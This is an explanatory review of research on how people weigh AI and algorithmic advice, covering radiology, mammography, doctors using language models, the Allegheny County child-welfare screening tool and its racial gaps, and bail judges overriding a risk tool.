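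Holstein and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from telling people what information a model lacks. They had 664 people predict the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, with help from a model. Participants saw eight facts about each house, such as its age and number of bathrooms, but the model lacked some of these. They made 12 practice predictions, learning the real price after each, and then 12 more without feedback. Some participants learned during practice that the model was missing information. Others also got a reminder with each house in the second round, telling them which facts the model lacked.

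The reminders made people more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but did not make them more accurate. People with little experience of browsing houses did worse if they were told only during practice that information was missing. The reminders reduced this harm.

It isn't clear why naming the variables helped in one experiment and not in the other. One possibility is that people who learn that a fact is missing still have to know how much weight to give it, and some of the missing facts about houses were only weakly related to price. The housing experiment also left less room for improvement, since participants in every group were already more accurate than the model alone. For a hotline, the result for inexperienced participants is a reason to be wary of training that only tells new staff that the tool lacks some information.

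Holstein and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people use a model more effectively when they are warned that a case may be unlike those the model learned from. The warning gives them a reason to change w for that case, but it doesn't show in which direction the model is wrong.

### Radiologists who read the same X-ray as the AI

In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants misjudged what the AI added even though they knew what information it used. The researchers told them that it used only the chest X-ray, explained how it had performed against radiologists in earlier research and showed them its output for 50 patients. Participants had to pass a comprehension test before starting. Afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

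The radiologists assessed patients in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Some radiologists assessed the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. This let the researchers see how the AI's prediction changed a particular doctor's opinion of a particular patient.

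The study used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly reduce their error. The radiologists could have gained accuracy from the AI, since an ideal combination of a radiologist's reading with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone.

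Gains in some cases offset losses in others, leaving the average flat. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it was uncertain. They also improved on patients they had been unsure about, and got worse on those they had confidently, and usually correctly, judged free of the condition.

In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence a weight of 0.88, on a log-odds scale where full weight is 1. If an AI prediction alone should multiply the odds of disease by 10, for example, a radiologist would multiply them by 10^0.26, or about 1.8.

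Because the radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's reading and their own, its prediction could also push their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist sees strong signs of it on an X-ray. The AI reads the same image and puts the chance at 30%. Since 30% is more than 10%, a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence becomes more confident. But with signs this strong, the AI would usually give a much higher number if the patient had the condition, so its 30% should make the radiologist less confident. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although weighing the evidence correctly would have meant lowering them.

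Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting the radiologists' assessments by how ignoring the overlap should affect them. In 25% of the assessments, the theory predicted that the AI would still help, and seeing the AI reduced the average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 22.5%, the theory predicted that the AI would move the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. In the other 52%, the theory made no firm prediction, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by their shares, the gain and the two losses nearly cancel out.

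Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result. Some participants could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus did not significantly change the effects. Participants were also about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. The AI dates from 2019. A better one would leave less for the radiologist to add, but it would still be limited to the information in the X-ray.

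The experiment suggests that a list of the algorithm's variables helps most when the person's private information is a separate fact, such as a promotion or a phone call. It helps less when the person and the algorithm use the same material, because the person then has to guess how the algorithm used it. A hotline screener faces both situations, because the tool lacks most of the information from the call but uses many of the records she has just looked up.

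In a newer experiment on a different task, checking facts online, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, largely because they overrated their own judgement. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. A person can therefore put less work into their own judgement when the AI is confident and still give that judgement too much weight.

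### Following wrong suggestions

In other experiments, professionals have made mistakes by following an AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

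The last column of the table combines the two reported rates to estimate how each group would do on 40 mammograms with 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

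Anyone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. The two less experienced groups of radiologists did worse, and the most experienced barely did better. The inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating on four-fifths of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, but also on a fifth of those with a right one. Trusting the system less on every mammogram would have reduced the first kind of error and increased the second.

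The drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. The radiologists never rated the mammograms unaided, and some of the drop is the loss of the help a right suggestion would have given them. The review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the system was a simulation. The researchers had also first given the radiologists good reason to trust it. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it succeed ten times out of ten can reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time. It was then right only 70% of the time. Still, the evidence against each wrong suggestion was on the screen, and the most experienced radiologists used that evidence more than twice as often as the least experienced.

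In a University of Nottingham pilot study, ten readers examined mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, readers made more errors of omission when using it: the median share of cancers they caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

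Eye tracking showed that readers looked a little less closely at the cancers the tool had missed. The rate at which their gaze settled on a spot fell from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second. This drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

In 14 cases where the tool had marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared the patient 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it, the opposite of the effect expected from automation bias. The tool gives each mark a score, and a low score may have reassured them. Readers may also have stopped marking suspicious spots of their own where the tool had marked nothing. But everyone read the mammograms without AI first, so a general drift towards calling fewer of them suspicious could explain part of both results.

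On brain scans, false alarms misled less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in blood vessels, with and without an AI's marks. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in seven of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Nine readers are too few to establish whether experience fully protects people, and the mammogram results suggest that it doesn't.

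These findings are consistent with the underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues measured, because a person can give good predictions too little weight and still be misled by bad ones. The form of the advice may also matter. The AI in their study gave probabilities that radiologists had to combine with other evidence, while the mammogram system suggested a rating that radiologists could simply accept. A numerical AFST score resembles the probabilities, while a high-risk notice resembles the suggested rating.

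### Doctors with faulty advice from a language model

Language models give advice in sentences, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial that tested what happens when that advice is wrong. The trial involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on such systems, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

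Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others. Consulting the model was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on each.

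However, the comparison group received correct advice and no group worked without advice, so the trial can't separate the harm done by flawed advice from the benefit of correct advice. If doctors would have scored 85% unaided, the flawed advice misled them badly. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed advice left their score unchanged, and the gap mainly reflects how much correct advice helped the other group.

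*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a later trial of whether cues could help doctors decide when to trust a newer model, GPT-5.1. In the trial, 72 doctors with similar training diagnosed six cases, again with errors planted in three recommendations. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The researchers derived this rating from three other language models. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

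The coloured light gives a doctor a reason to trust the model more in some cases than in others, which a single figure for its overall accuracy can't do. But the trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The light also drew on three more models, so the doctors had better evidence and may not have become any better at finding mistakes themselves. The researchers planted the errors in both trials, so neither measures how often current models would make such mistakes unprompted.

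### Aversion and appreciation

Much of the older research is about whether people generally like or dislike advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between tying their bonus to an algorithm's forecasts and tying it to a human's. Those who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, chose it less often, even if they had seen it beat the human.

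Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that people moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from another person. In six experiments, participants made estimates, such as how popular a song would become, and revised them after getting advice. The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among those with forecasting expertise.

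The two findings are easier to reconcile given what people compared the algorithm with and what they had seen of it. Someone may prefer an algorithm to a stranger and still prefer their own judgement to both. Hotline staff compare the score with their own judgement, which is one more reason to expect aversion from them. Seeing an algorithm make mistakes doesn't always put people off. Logg and colleagues cite older work in which people agreed more with an argument when it was attributed to an "expert system" rather than a human, and kept this preference after seeing the system err.

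But even a correct account of people's attitudes would mostly explain the average size of w. If the shop manager sees the algorithm fail and lowers w from 0.5 to 0.2, the umbrella prediction worsens from 105 to 108, but the sunscreen prediction improves from 125 to 140, the correct value. Aversion improves the predictions for which the manager has valuable private information and makes the others worse.

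### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combinations therefore did not, on average, achieve complementarity, in which a person and a tool together decide better than either would alone.

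The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains. The combination also tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. The pooled experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. The pattern suggests that people's changes to the AI's answers would more often do harm on tasks where the AI now outperforms them.

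That inference is weaker when the person has information the AI lacks. If both are given the same photograph, the person may have nothing to add, however well they weigh the AI's answer. In the housing experiment by Holstein and colleagues, participants had facts that the model lacked, and they outperformed it in every group, even without a reminder of what was missing.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to find the best policy for assigning each X-ray, based on the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who could see the prediction. If missing a disease is harmful enough, the best policy for one of the main conditions involved a radiologist in 51% of cases, and in most of these the radiologist did not see the prediction. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the policy would have assigned many more cases to a radiologist with the AI.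 This matches Amin and colleagues' theoretical result for people who neglect a large overlap.

These findings don't justify hiding scores from hotline screeners. A radiologist without the AI still has the whole X-ray, but a screener without the score loses a summary of records she hasn't had time to read. A tool that decided alone would lack the information from the phone call. The overlap between the score and what screeners already know has to be measured at each hotline, because it depends on how much of the file they read before they see the score.

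### From the laboratory to the hotline

Experimenters usually include far more wrong advice than a useful tool would give, since otherwise they would have too few errors to study. The tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases in the Nottingham study. Suppose the mammogram system that Dratsch and colleagues simulated had been wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%, and the inexperienced radiologists had responded to correct and incorrect suggestions as they did in the study. They would have been right on about 77% of mammograms instead of 62%. Copying the system would have made them right 95% of the time, so their main fault would have been rejecting too many good suggestions. But people might behave differently with a more reliable system, either because they check it less or because an error surprises them more.

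Participants in these experiments risked losing a bonus at most. A screener may fear that a child will die after she closes a report, and that her supervisor will ask why she ignored a high score. These fears could make her read the evidence more carefully, or follow the score because that is easier to defend. We can't tell which is more likely from the radiologists' indifference to a $120 bonus.

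Hotline staff also learn less from experience than laboratory participants learn from practice. The house-price participants learned the true price after each of 12 practice predictions. Allegheny staff had used their tool for years, but when they screen out a report, they rarely learn whether the child was in danger, and when they screen one in, they can't see what would have happened otherwise. So they have little chance to discover that they give the score the wrong weight.

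The promotion in the shop example was certain to happen, and the extra facts about the houses were true. At a hotline, however, the private information is often what somebody has told the screener, so she has to decide how far to believe it before she can weigh it against a score.

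## Child-welfare records before and after a score was introduced

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers see how hotline staff treat wrong scores in real cases. From the AFST's introduction in August 2016 until February 2019, faulty database queries fed the model zeros in place of some facts about families, including parts of their child-welfare history. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but many were too low, and staff did not know about the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw in the first 17 months with the scores the model should have produced.

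### Wrong scores on the screen

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Staff who followed the score alone would have screened in both groups at about the same rate. Some reports should have carried a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but their displayed score was too low to trigger it. Staff screened these in about as often as reports that did carry the flag, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

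The investigations that followed suggest that staff were picking out families in more serious trouble. Investigators accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with only 15% of the other families they investigated in that range.

The fault also caused some reports to be flagged by mistake. Staff screened in 57% of these, compared with 66% of all flagged reports.

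None of this proves that staff noticed anything wrong with a score, because a screener who read the family's file, listened to the caller and never looked at the score could have produced the same pattern. But staff as a whole did not ignore the tool. Before it was introduced, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for a flag. Afterwards they screened in 71%, while the share of all reports they screened in stayed at about 45%.

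The fault is also a better test of whether staff catch errors than of whether they use information the tool lacks. Staff could see the correct records in the county's database. A screener who saw a score of 12 beside a long list of earlier reports had good reason to doubt the score, but the tool was supposed to have counted those reports already. By contrast, no database would show that a grandmother had moved in last week. Details from the calls may also have helped staff, but nobody can separate their influence from that of the records in these data.

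In a longer analysis from 2022, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the fault had not affected reports at random. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of being screened in were 1.7 times as high for those with too low a displayed score as for the rest. The odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case were 2.8 times as high. If staff had only made up for the fault, they would have screened in both groups about equally often. The fault must have tended to affect more worrying families, so part of the gap between 60% and 30% probably reflects differences between families rather than correction by staff.

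The evidence on mistaken flags is even weaker, since the 2022 data contain only 41 of them. With so few reports, an observed screen-in rate of 57% is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 72%, which includes the 66% for flagged reports in general. There is also weak evidence of overreliance. The odds that staff screened in a report with a mistaken flag were about 2.4 times as high as for similar reports without one, and the resulting investigations led to services less often. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Staff may well have doubted mistaken flags more than correct ones and still followed some of them.

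### Staff who never worked without the tool

Many of the screeners in the glitch study had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would catch the tool's mistakes equally well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 11 veteran screeners, 16 regular screeners who had started after the tool's introduction and 49 temporary workers, using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019.

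Newer screeners' decisions tracked the score more closely than veterans' did. Among otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with an increase of 1.1 percentage points in the chance that a newer screener would screen the report in, compared with 0.8 for a veteran. Over the full scale from 1 to 20, the increase was about 21 percentage points for newer staff and 15 for veterans. Newer staff also screened in fewer reports overall, with a difference of about six percentage points at a score of 13, which is close to the average. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex reports to experienced staff, which could explain some of this difference.

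Experience made no clear difference to how often staff caught errors. Among unflagged reports, all three groups screened in reports with a wrongly low score 14 to 15 percentage points more often than reports for which the same score was correct. This is reassuring about newer staff, although they worked at the same hotline as the veterans and could consult the same files. It is harder to say what would happen once nobody there remembered working without a score.

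Staff had more trouble with scores that were too high. They screened in those reports only about four percentage points less often than reports for which the same score was correct. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about not missing a child than about avoiding a needless visit. It may also be easier to spot an alarming record that a low score left out than to work out why a score is too high.

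Cheng and Chouldechova stress that they studied patterns in decisions, not the quality of those decisions. Newer staff paid closer attention to the score than veterans did, which could mean that the newer staff relied on it too much or that the veterans gave it too little weight.

### Two baselines for the racial gap

Researchers using the same county's records reached conclusions about race that sound contradictory because they measured against different baselines. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues concluded that workers reduced the algorithm's racial disparities, while Rittenhouse and colleagues concluded that the algorithm reduced racial disparities at the hotline.

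Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that screens in every child above a certain score. The rule would have screened in 58% of the children in the data, far more than the 26% who qualified for a flag. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives new figures based on corrected data from the county. The rule would have screened in 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers who could see the scores screened in 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

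Rittenhouse and colleagues call that comparison purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared the hotline's decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, the rate at which staff screened in referrals was 10.9 percentage points higher for those involving Black children than for those involving only white children. After the tool was introduced, the gap fell by 3.3 percentage points.

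The table shows these results beside those from the 2022 glitch analysis, which made both comparisons. The figures are percentage-point gaps in screen-in rates.

| Source | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | not estimated |

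The researchers used different dates and exclusions, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared Black children with all others, so only figures in the same row are directly comparable. De-Arteaga and colleagues set their hypothetical rule to screen in as many reports as staff did, so the wider gap under the rule isn't just a result of investigating more families.

An invented example shows how a tool that would widen the racial gap in investigations on its own can narrow it in use. Suppose 40 of every 100 reported Black families have high scores, compared with 20 of every 100 white families. Staff investigate 30% of low-scoring families of either race. Before they have the tool, they investigate 70% of high-scoring Black families and 50% of high-scoring white families. That makes 46 investigations per 100 Black families and 34 per 100 white families, a gap of 12 points.

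Once the tool is introduced, its default leads staff to investigate 75% of high-scoring families of either race. The totals become 48 and 39, a gap of nine points. If staff always followed the score, investigating every high-scoring family and no others, the totals would be 40 and 20, a gap of 20 points. The tool narrows the gap because staff now treat high-scoring families of both races alike. The gap stays smaller than it would be if they always followed the score because they also investigate some low-scoring families and don't investigate some high-scoring ones.

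The county's data fit this account fairly well. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest change among referrals scored 18 to 20, where the gap fell by six points, or 65%. They attribute much of this drop to the default of investigating high-scoring reports. By contrast, *Better Together* (2025), a field trial of a tool in another county, found smaller racial gaps in investigations among low-risk children.

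It is less certain that the overall gap in Allegheny fell and stayed down. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in the gap, and Stapleton and colleagues' figures imply a drop of less than one point. Rittenhouse and colleagues cover a longer period, but their yearly estimates show the gap falling sharply when the county introduced the tool and then widening again, though not to its original size. The reduction clearly lasted only among high-scoring referrals.

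It is also unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to race itself. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, after the county fixed the fault, staff screened in referrals about Black children 5.5 percentage points more often than referrals about white children with the same score. When they also adjusted for allegations, ages and other details of the referral, the difference shrank to 0.7 points, which could be chance. Rittenhouse and colleagues made similar adjustments but still found a gap of 6.4 points before the tool was introduced and about three points afterward. The results may differ because Cheng and Chouldechova distinguished 237 types of allegation, about ten times as many as Rittenhouse and colleagues.

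A few workers told Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues that they consciously tried to counter racial disparities, according to GroupLens, but most thought they had narrowed the tool's racial gap as a side effect of judging each family's situation as a whole. They thought the tool scored families too high for having long records with public agencies, which Black families more often have.

A narrower racial gap does not show that the workers' overrides were good. Tossing a coin for every child would, on average, produce no gap. Staff who followed the hypothetical rule for 40% of children and tossed a coin for the rest would have had a gap of about seven points, the same as the real workers' gap.

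### Removals and missed cases

Rittenhouse and colleagues also examined what happened to children after the screening decision. They estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. They used abuse reports as a comparison group to separate the tool's effect from other changes in the county, since the county investigates all abuse reports regardless of score. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to almost no change, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Without the comparison group, the estimated reduction is 1.9 points and much more precise, but it could include the effects of other policies.

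Rittenhouse and colleagues found that staff overlooked fewer Black children in danger after the score was introduced. Had the gap narrowed because staff overlooked more of them, that would have been no improvement. The share of referrals that were screened out and then followed by a foster care placement within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. The researchers describe the fall as larger for white children (22% against 11%), but in absolute terms each group had about three fewer missed cases per 1,000 referrals.

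Investigations that led to no placement also became slightly less common overall. They became more common among high-scoring referrals, as one would expect when the default sends investigators to more of those families. Whether that increase was justified depends on how much the visits helped or harmed the families, which the placement data don't measure.

Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who helped build the AFST, still work with the county on other projects and disclose interests in a data-analytics consulting company. These ties are a good reason for outsiders to repeat the analysis, though they don't make the results wrong. Outsiders can ask the county for the data.

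### The ACLU's audit and the county's reply

*The Devil is in the Details*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), examined the tool itself instead of the people using it. Researchers obtained data from the county on referrals from 2010 to 2014 and the weights of a version of the model in use in 2021.

The first objection is to showing staff one result for a whole household. In a hypothetical family, children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the five-year-old, who has the lowest score, but the screener sees only a high-risk notice for the family. When children were scored individually, Black and non-Black children were about equally likely to get most scores. Under the county's household rules, 33% of Black households would have counted as high-risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. The difference remained among households of the same size,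 so the number of children does not fully explain it.

The example also matters for reliance, because a screener who knew that only the 15-year-old had a high score might ask different questions or have a better reason to override the notice. The county could reply that staff have to assess every child in the home, as they did before the tool existed, and that a score of 18 for the eldest deserves attention even if the caller was worried about the youngest. Showing all three scores would let the screener consider both points.

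The ACLU also objects to some of the records the model used. In the data, 27% of Black households had a member with a history of juvenile probation, compared with 9% of other households. If the alleged perpetrator had a record of mental-health or addiction treatment, that could raise a child's score by up to three points when everything else was identical.

The researchers then retrained the model without the juvenile-probation records. The chance that it would rank a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. Leaving out the behavioural-health records also made very little difference. This weakens the case that the county needs these records for accuracy, though a small average loss can hide larger changes for particular families. Leaving records out would not eliminate the racial disparity either. When the researchers removed all the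 inputs that record whether someone had ever been in a given system, the racial gap in recommended investigations fell only from 17.4 to 15.6 points in referrals involving five or more people.

The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by the time it published. A county spokesman, Mark Bertolet, later declined to answer detailed questions about criticisms of the tool's data, including the ACLU's, according to Youth Today. He said the county does not comment on lawsuits or legal matters.

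The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published the county's fullest public defence of the tool, a research summary, in April 2024. The summary argues that critics should compare the tool with realistic alternatives, such as unaided staff or checklists filled in by hand. In a California study it cites, 75% of the children whom a similar model rated as very high risk entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group identified by the state's checklist.

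On race, the department relied on an earlier version of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which reported an 83% reduction in the racial gap in screening among the highest-risk referrals. The published version reports 65%. Either figure contradicts the claim that the tool made the hotline's decisions more unequal. The ACLU also objects that a county can choose which records to hold against a family and should not treat that choice as a technical matter.

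### When staff are right to ignore a tool

Staff who pay little attention to a score are under-relying on it only if it is accurate enough to justify more attention. Illinois used a commercial program that rated thousands of children as having a 90% or greater chance of death or injury. If those ratings had been calibrated, at least 900 of every 1,000 children who received them would have died or been injured. The state dropped the program in 2017 after the head of its child-welfare agency called it unreliable, the Chicago Tribune reported that December.

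A caseworker could see, without knowing how the program worked, that this was not happening. It was therefore reasonable to ignore a 90% rating from a tool that raised far too many alarms. The AFST has a much better record. About half of the investigated children in its highest-risk group entered foster care within two years, so it would have been much harder for Allegheny staff to justify overriding most of its alarms.

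### Why agency records can't easily grade an override

When Allegheny's supervisors screen out a report, their decision also changes what the agency later records about the child. This makes it hard to use the later records of screened-out children to judge whether supervisors override the right flags.

Suppose that supervisors toss a coin to decide which half of 200 high-risk flags to override, and that each resulting group of 100 families contains 30 children in danger. The county investigates the families whose flags were not overridden, finds enough evidence to remove 20 of the 30 children and misses the other ten. It screens out the other families, and nobody visits them unless someone calls again. New callers report 15 of the 30 children in that group within the follow-up period, and the county removes ten of those 15.

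The records show removals in 20% of the investigated families and 10% of the families that supervisors screened out. The supervisors chose by tossing a coin, but the lower rate makes them look good at identifying safe families. The 20 endangered children who stayed at home in the screened-out group count as successful overrides.

An investigation can also prevent the removal that would have justified it, for instance if the investigator arranges childcare for a toddler left alone at night. Rittenhouse and colleagues' other measure was investigations that substantiated none of the allegations. These fell by 18% for both Black and white families, but the same agency judges whether an allegation is substantiated.

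Removals also depend on officials' judgement. A judge orders them, but each case starts with an investigator, who may be influenced by the same long file that raised the family's score. For example, a supervisor might override a flag because most of the file comes from a feuding ex-husband's calls. If he calls again and a different official takes the file at face value, the resulting removal would count as proof that the supervisor was wrong.

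Allegheny hides the score from investigators, which keeps it from influencing them directly. But the score can still affect which families they visit, and the county can only remove children whose families come to its attention. The ACLU calls this a feedback loop because the tool helps produce the outcomes used to judge its accuracy.

Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that mistaken removals matter less for their before-and-after comparison, since the tool was unlikely to change how often officials make them. This argument is reasonable for a broad trend but less useful for judging overrides, because officials may be more inclined to remove children from the kinds of families whose scores supervisors tend to override.

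The choice of records can change whether the tool alone or workers using it appear more accurate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues first reported that the tool alone would have made accurate decisions for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for workers using it. With the county's corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues now say that it is not possible to draw a clear conclusion about which is more accurate.

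Overall accuracy would be a poor guide even with perfect data, because it counts a missed child and a needless visit as equally bad. Only about 5% of the referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied led to a removal within three months. A county that screened out every report would see even fewer removals, so this measure would rate nearly all of its decisions as correct.

If calls were assigned to screeners at random, lenient and strict screeners would receive similar families, and researchers could attribute any difference in the children's later outcomes to the screeners' decisions. Allegheny does not appear to assign calls at random, so Rittenhouse and colleagues could only estimate a range for the racial gap in screening. They estimated that staff screened in Black children more often than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, by 8.8 to 10.4 percentage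 points before the tool and 6.2 to 7.2 after it.

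## Records of overrides in courts, hiring, policing and emergency medicine

Unlike Allegheny's hotline, bail courts in one large mid-Atlantic city assign cases almost at random. Judges there work rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge each person gets is largely a matter of chance. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used this to compare 62 judges with the risk tool that advised them, in 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020.

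### Bail judges against their algorithm

The tool adds up points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest before trial. It recommends detention only when the new-arrest score is 6, which happened in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

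A judge may override the tool because she is more lenient than its designers, which doesn't make her a worse predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they count how many of those people miss court or get arrested, then estimate how many would have if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

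This is a fairer test than it would be in most courts, because the city's bail judges may by law consider only the risk of such misconduct. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores also influence felony sentences, but a sentencing judge can have good reasons unrelated to prediction for departing from a score.

The judge kept some of those low-scoring defendants in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But for most of the lower scores, at least one judge released everyone. Because defendants are assigned to judges at random, the ones that judge released show how everyone with the same scores would have behaved. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, fit a straight line and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Without random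 assignment, the same records would be consistent with any share of the judges, from none to 98%, doing worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, overriding the algorithm raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The 90% and 10% shares were the same in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

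They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. That figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 97%. It arises because 15.9% of the people whom judges released went on to commit misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Taken literally, these rates mean that the people judges detained were safer on average than those they released. But the 14.7% could be off by about two points in either direction, so it is safer to conclude that most judges did about as well as chance in choosing whom to detain.

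The 90% figure is better supported. The lower end of its confidence interval is about 78%, and the result hardly changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by the harm it does. The people released by judges who detained more committed no less misconduct, which is hard to explain if those judges were picking out the dangerous people to detain.

### What the better judges did differently

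The 10% were probably not just lucky. Angelova and colleagues measured each judge's results separately for the earlier and later halves of their cases. A judge who did one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second.

The researchers then divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The two groups overrode the tool equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. They also did not differ in years on the bench, possession of a law degree or political party. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers tested about eight characteristics and this result only just reached statistical significance, so it may be a coincidence.

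To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained a separate model to imitate each group's release decisions using only the tool's inputs. Each model reproduced the judges' habits without their extra information. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The stronger judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore came mostly from how they used information that was not among the tool's inputs.

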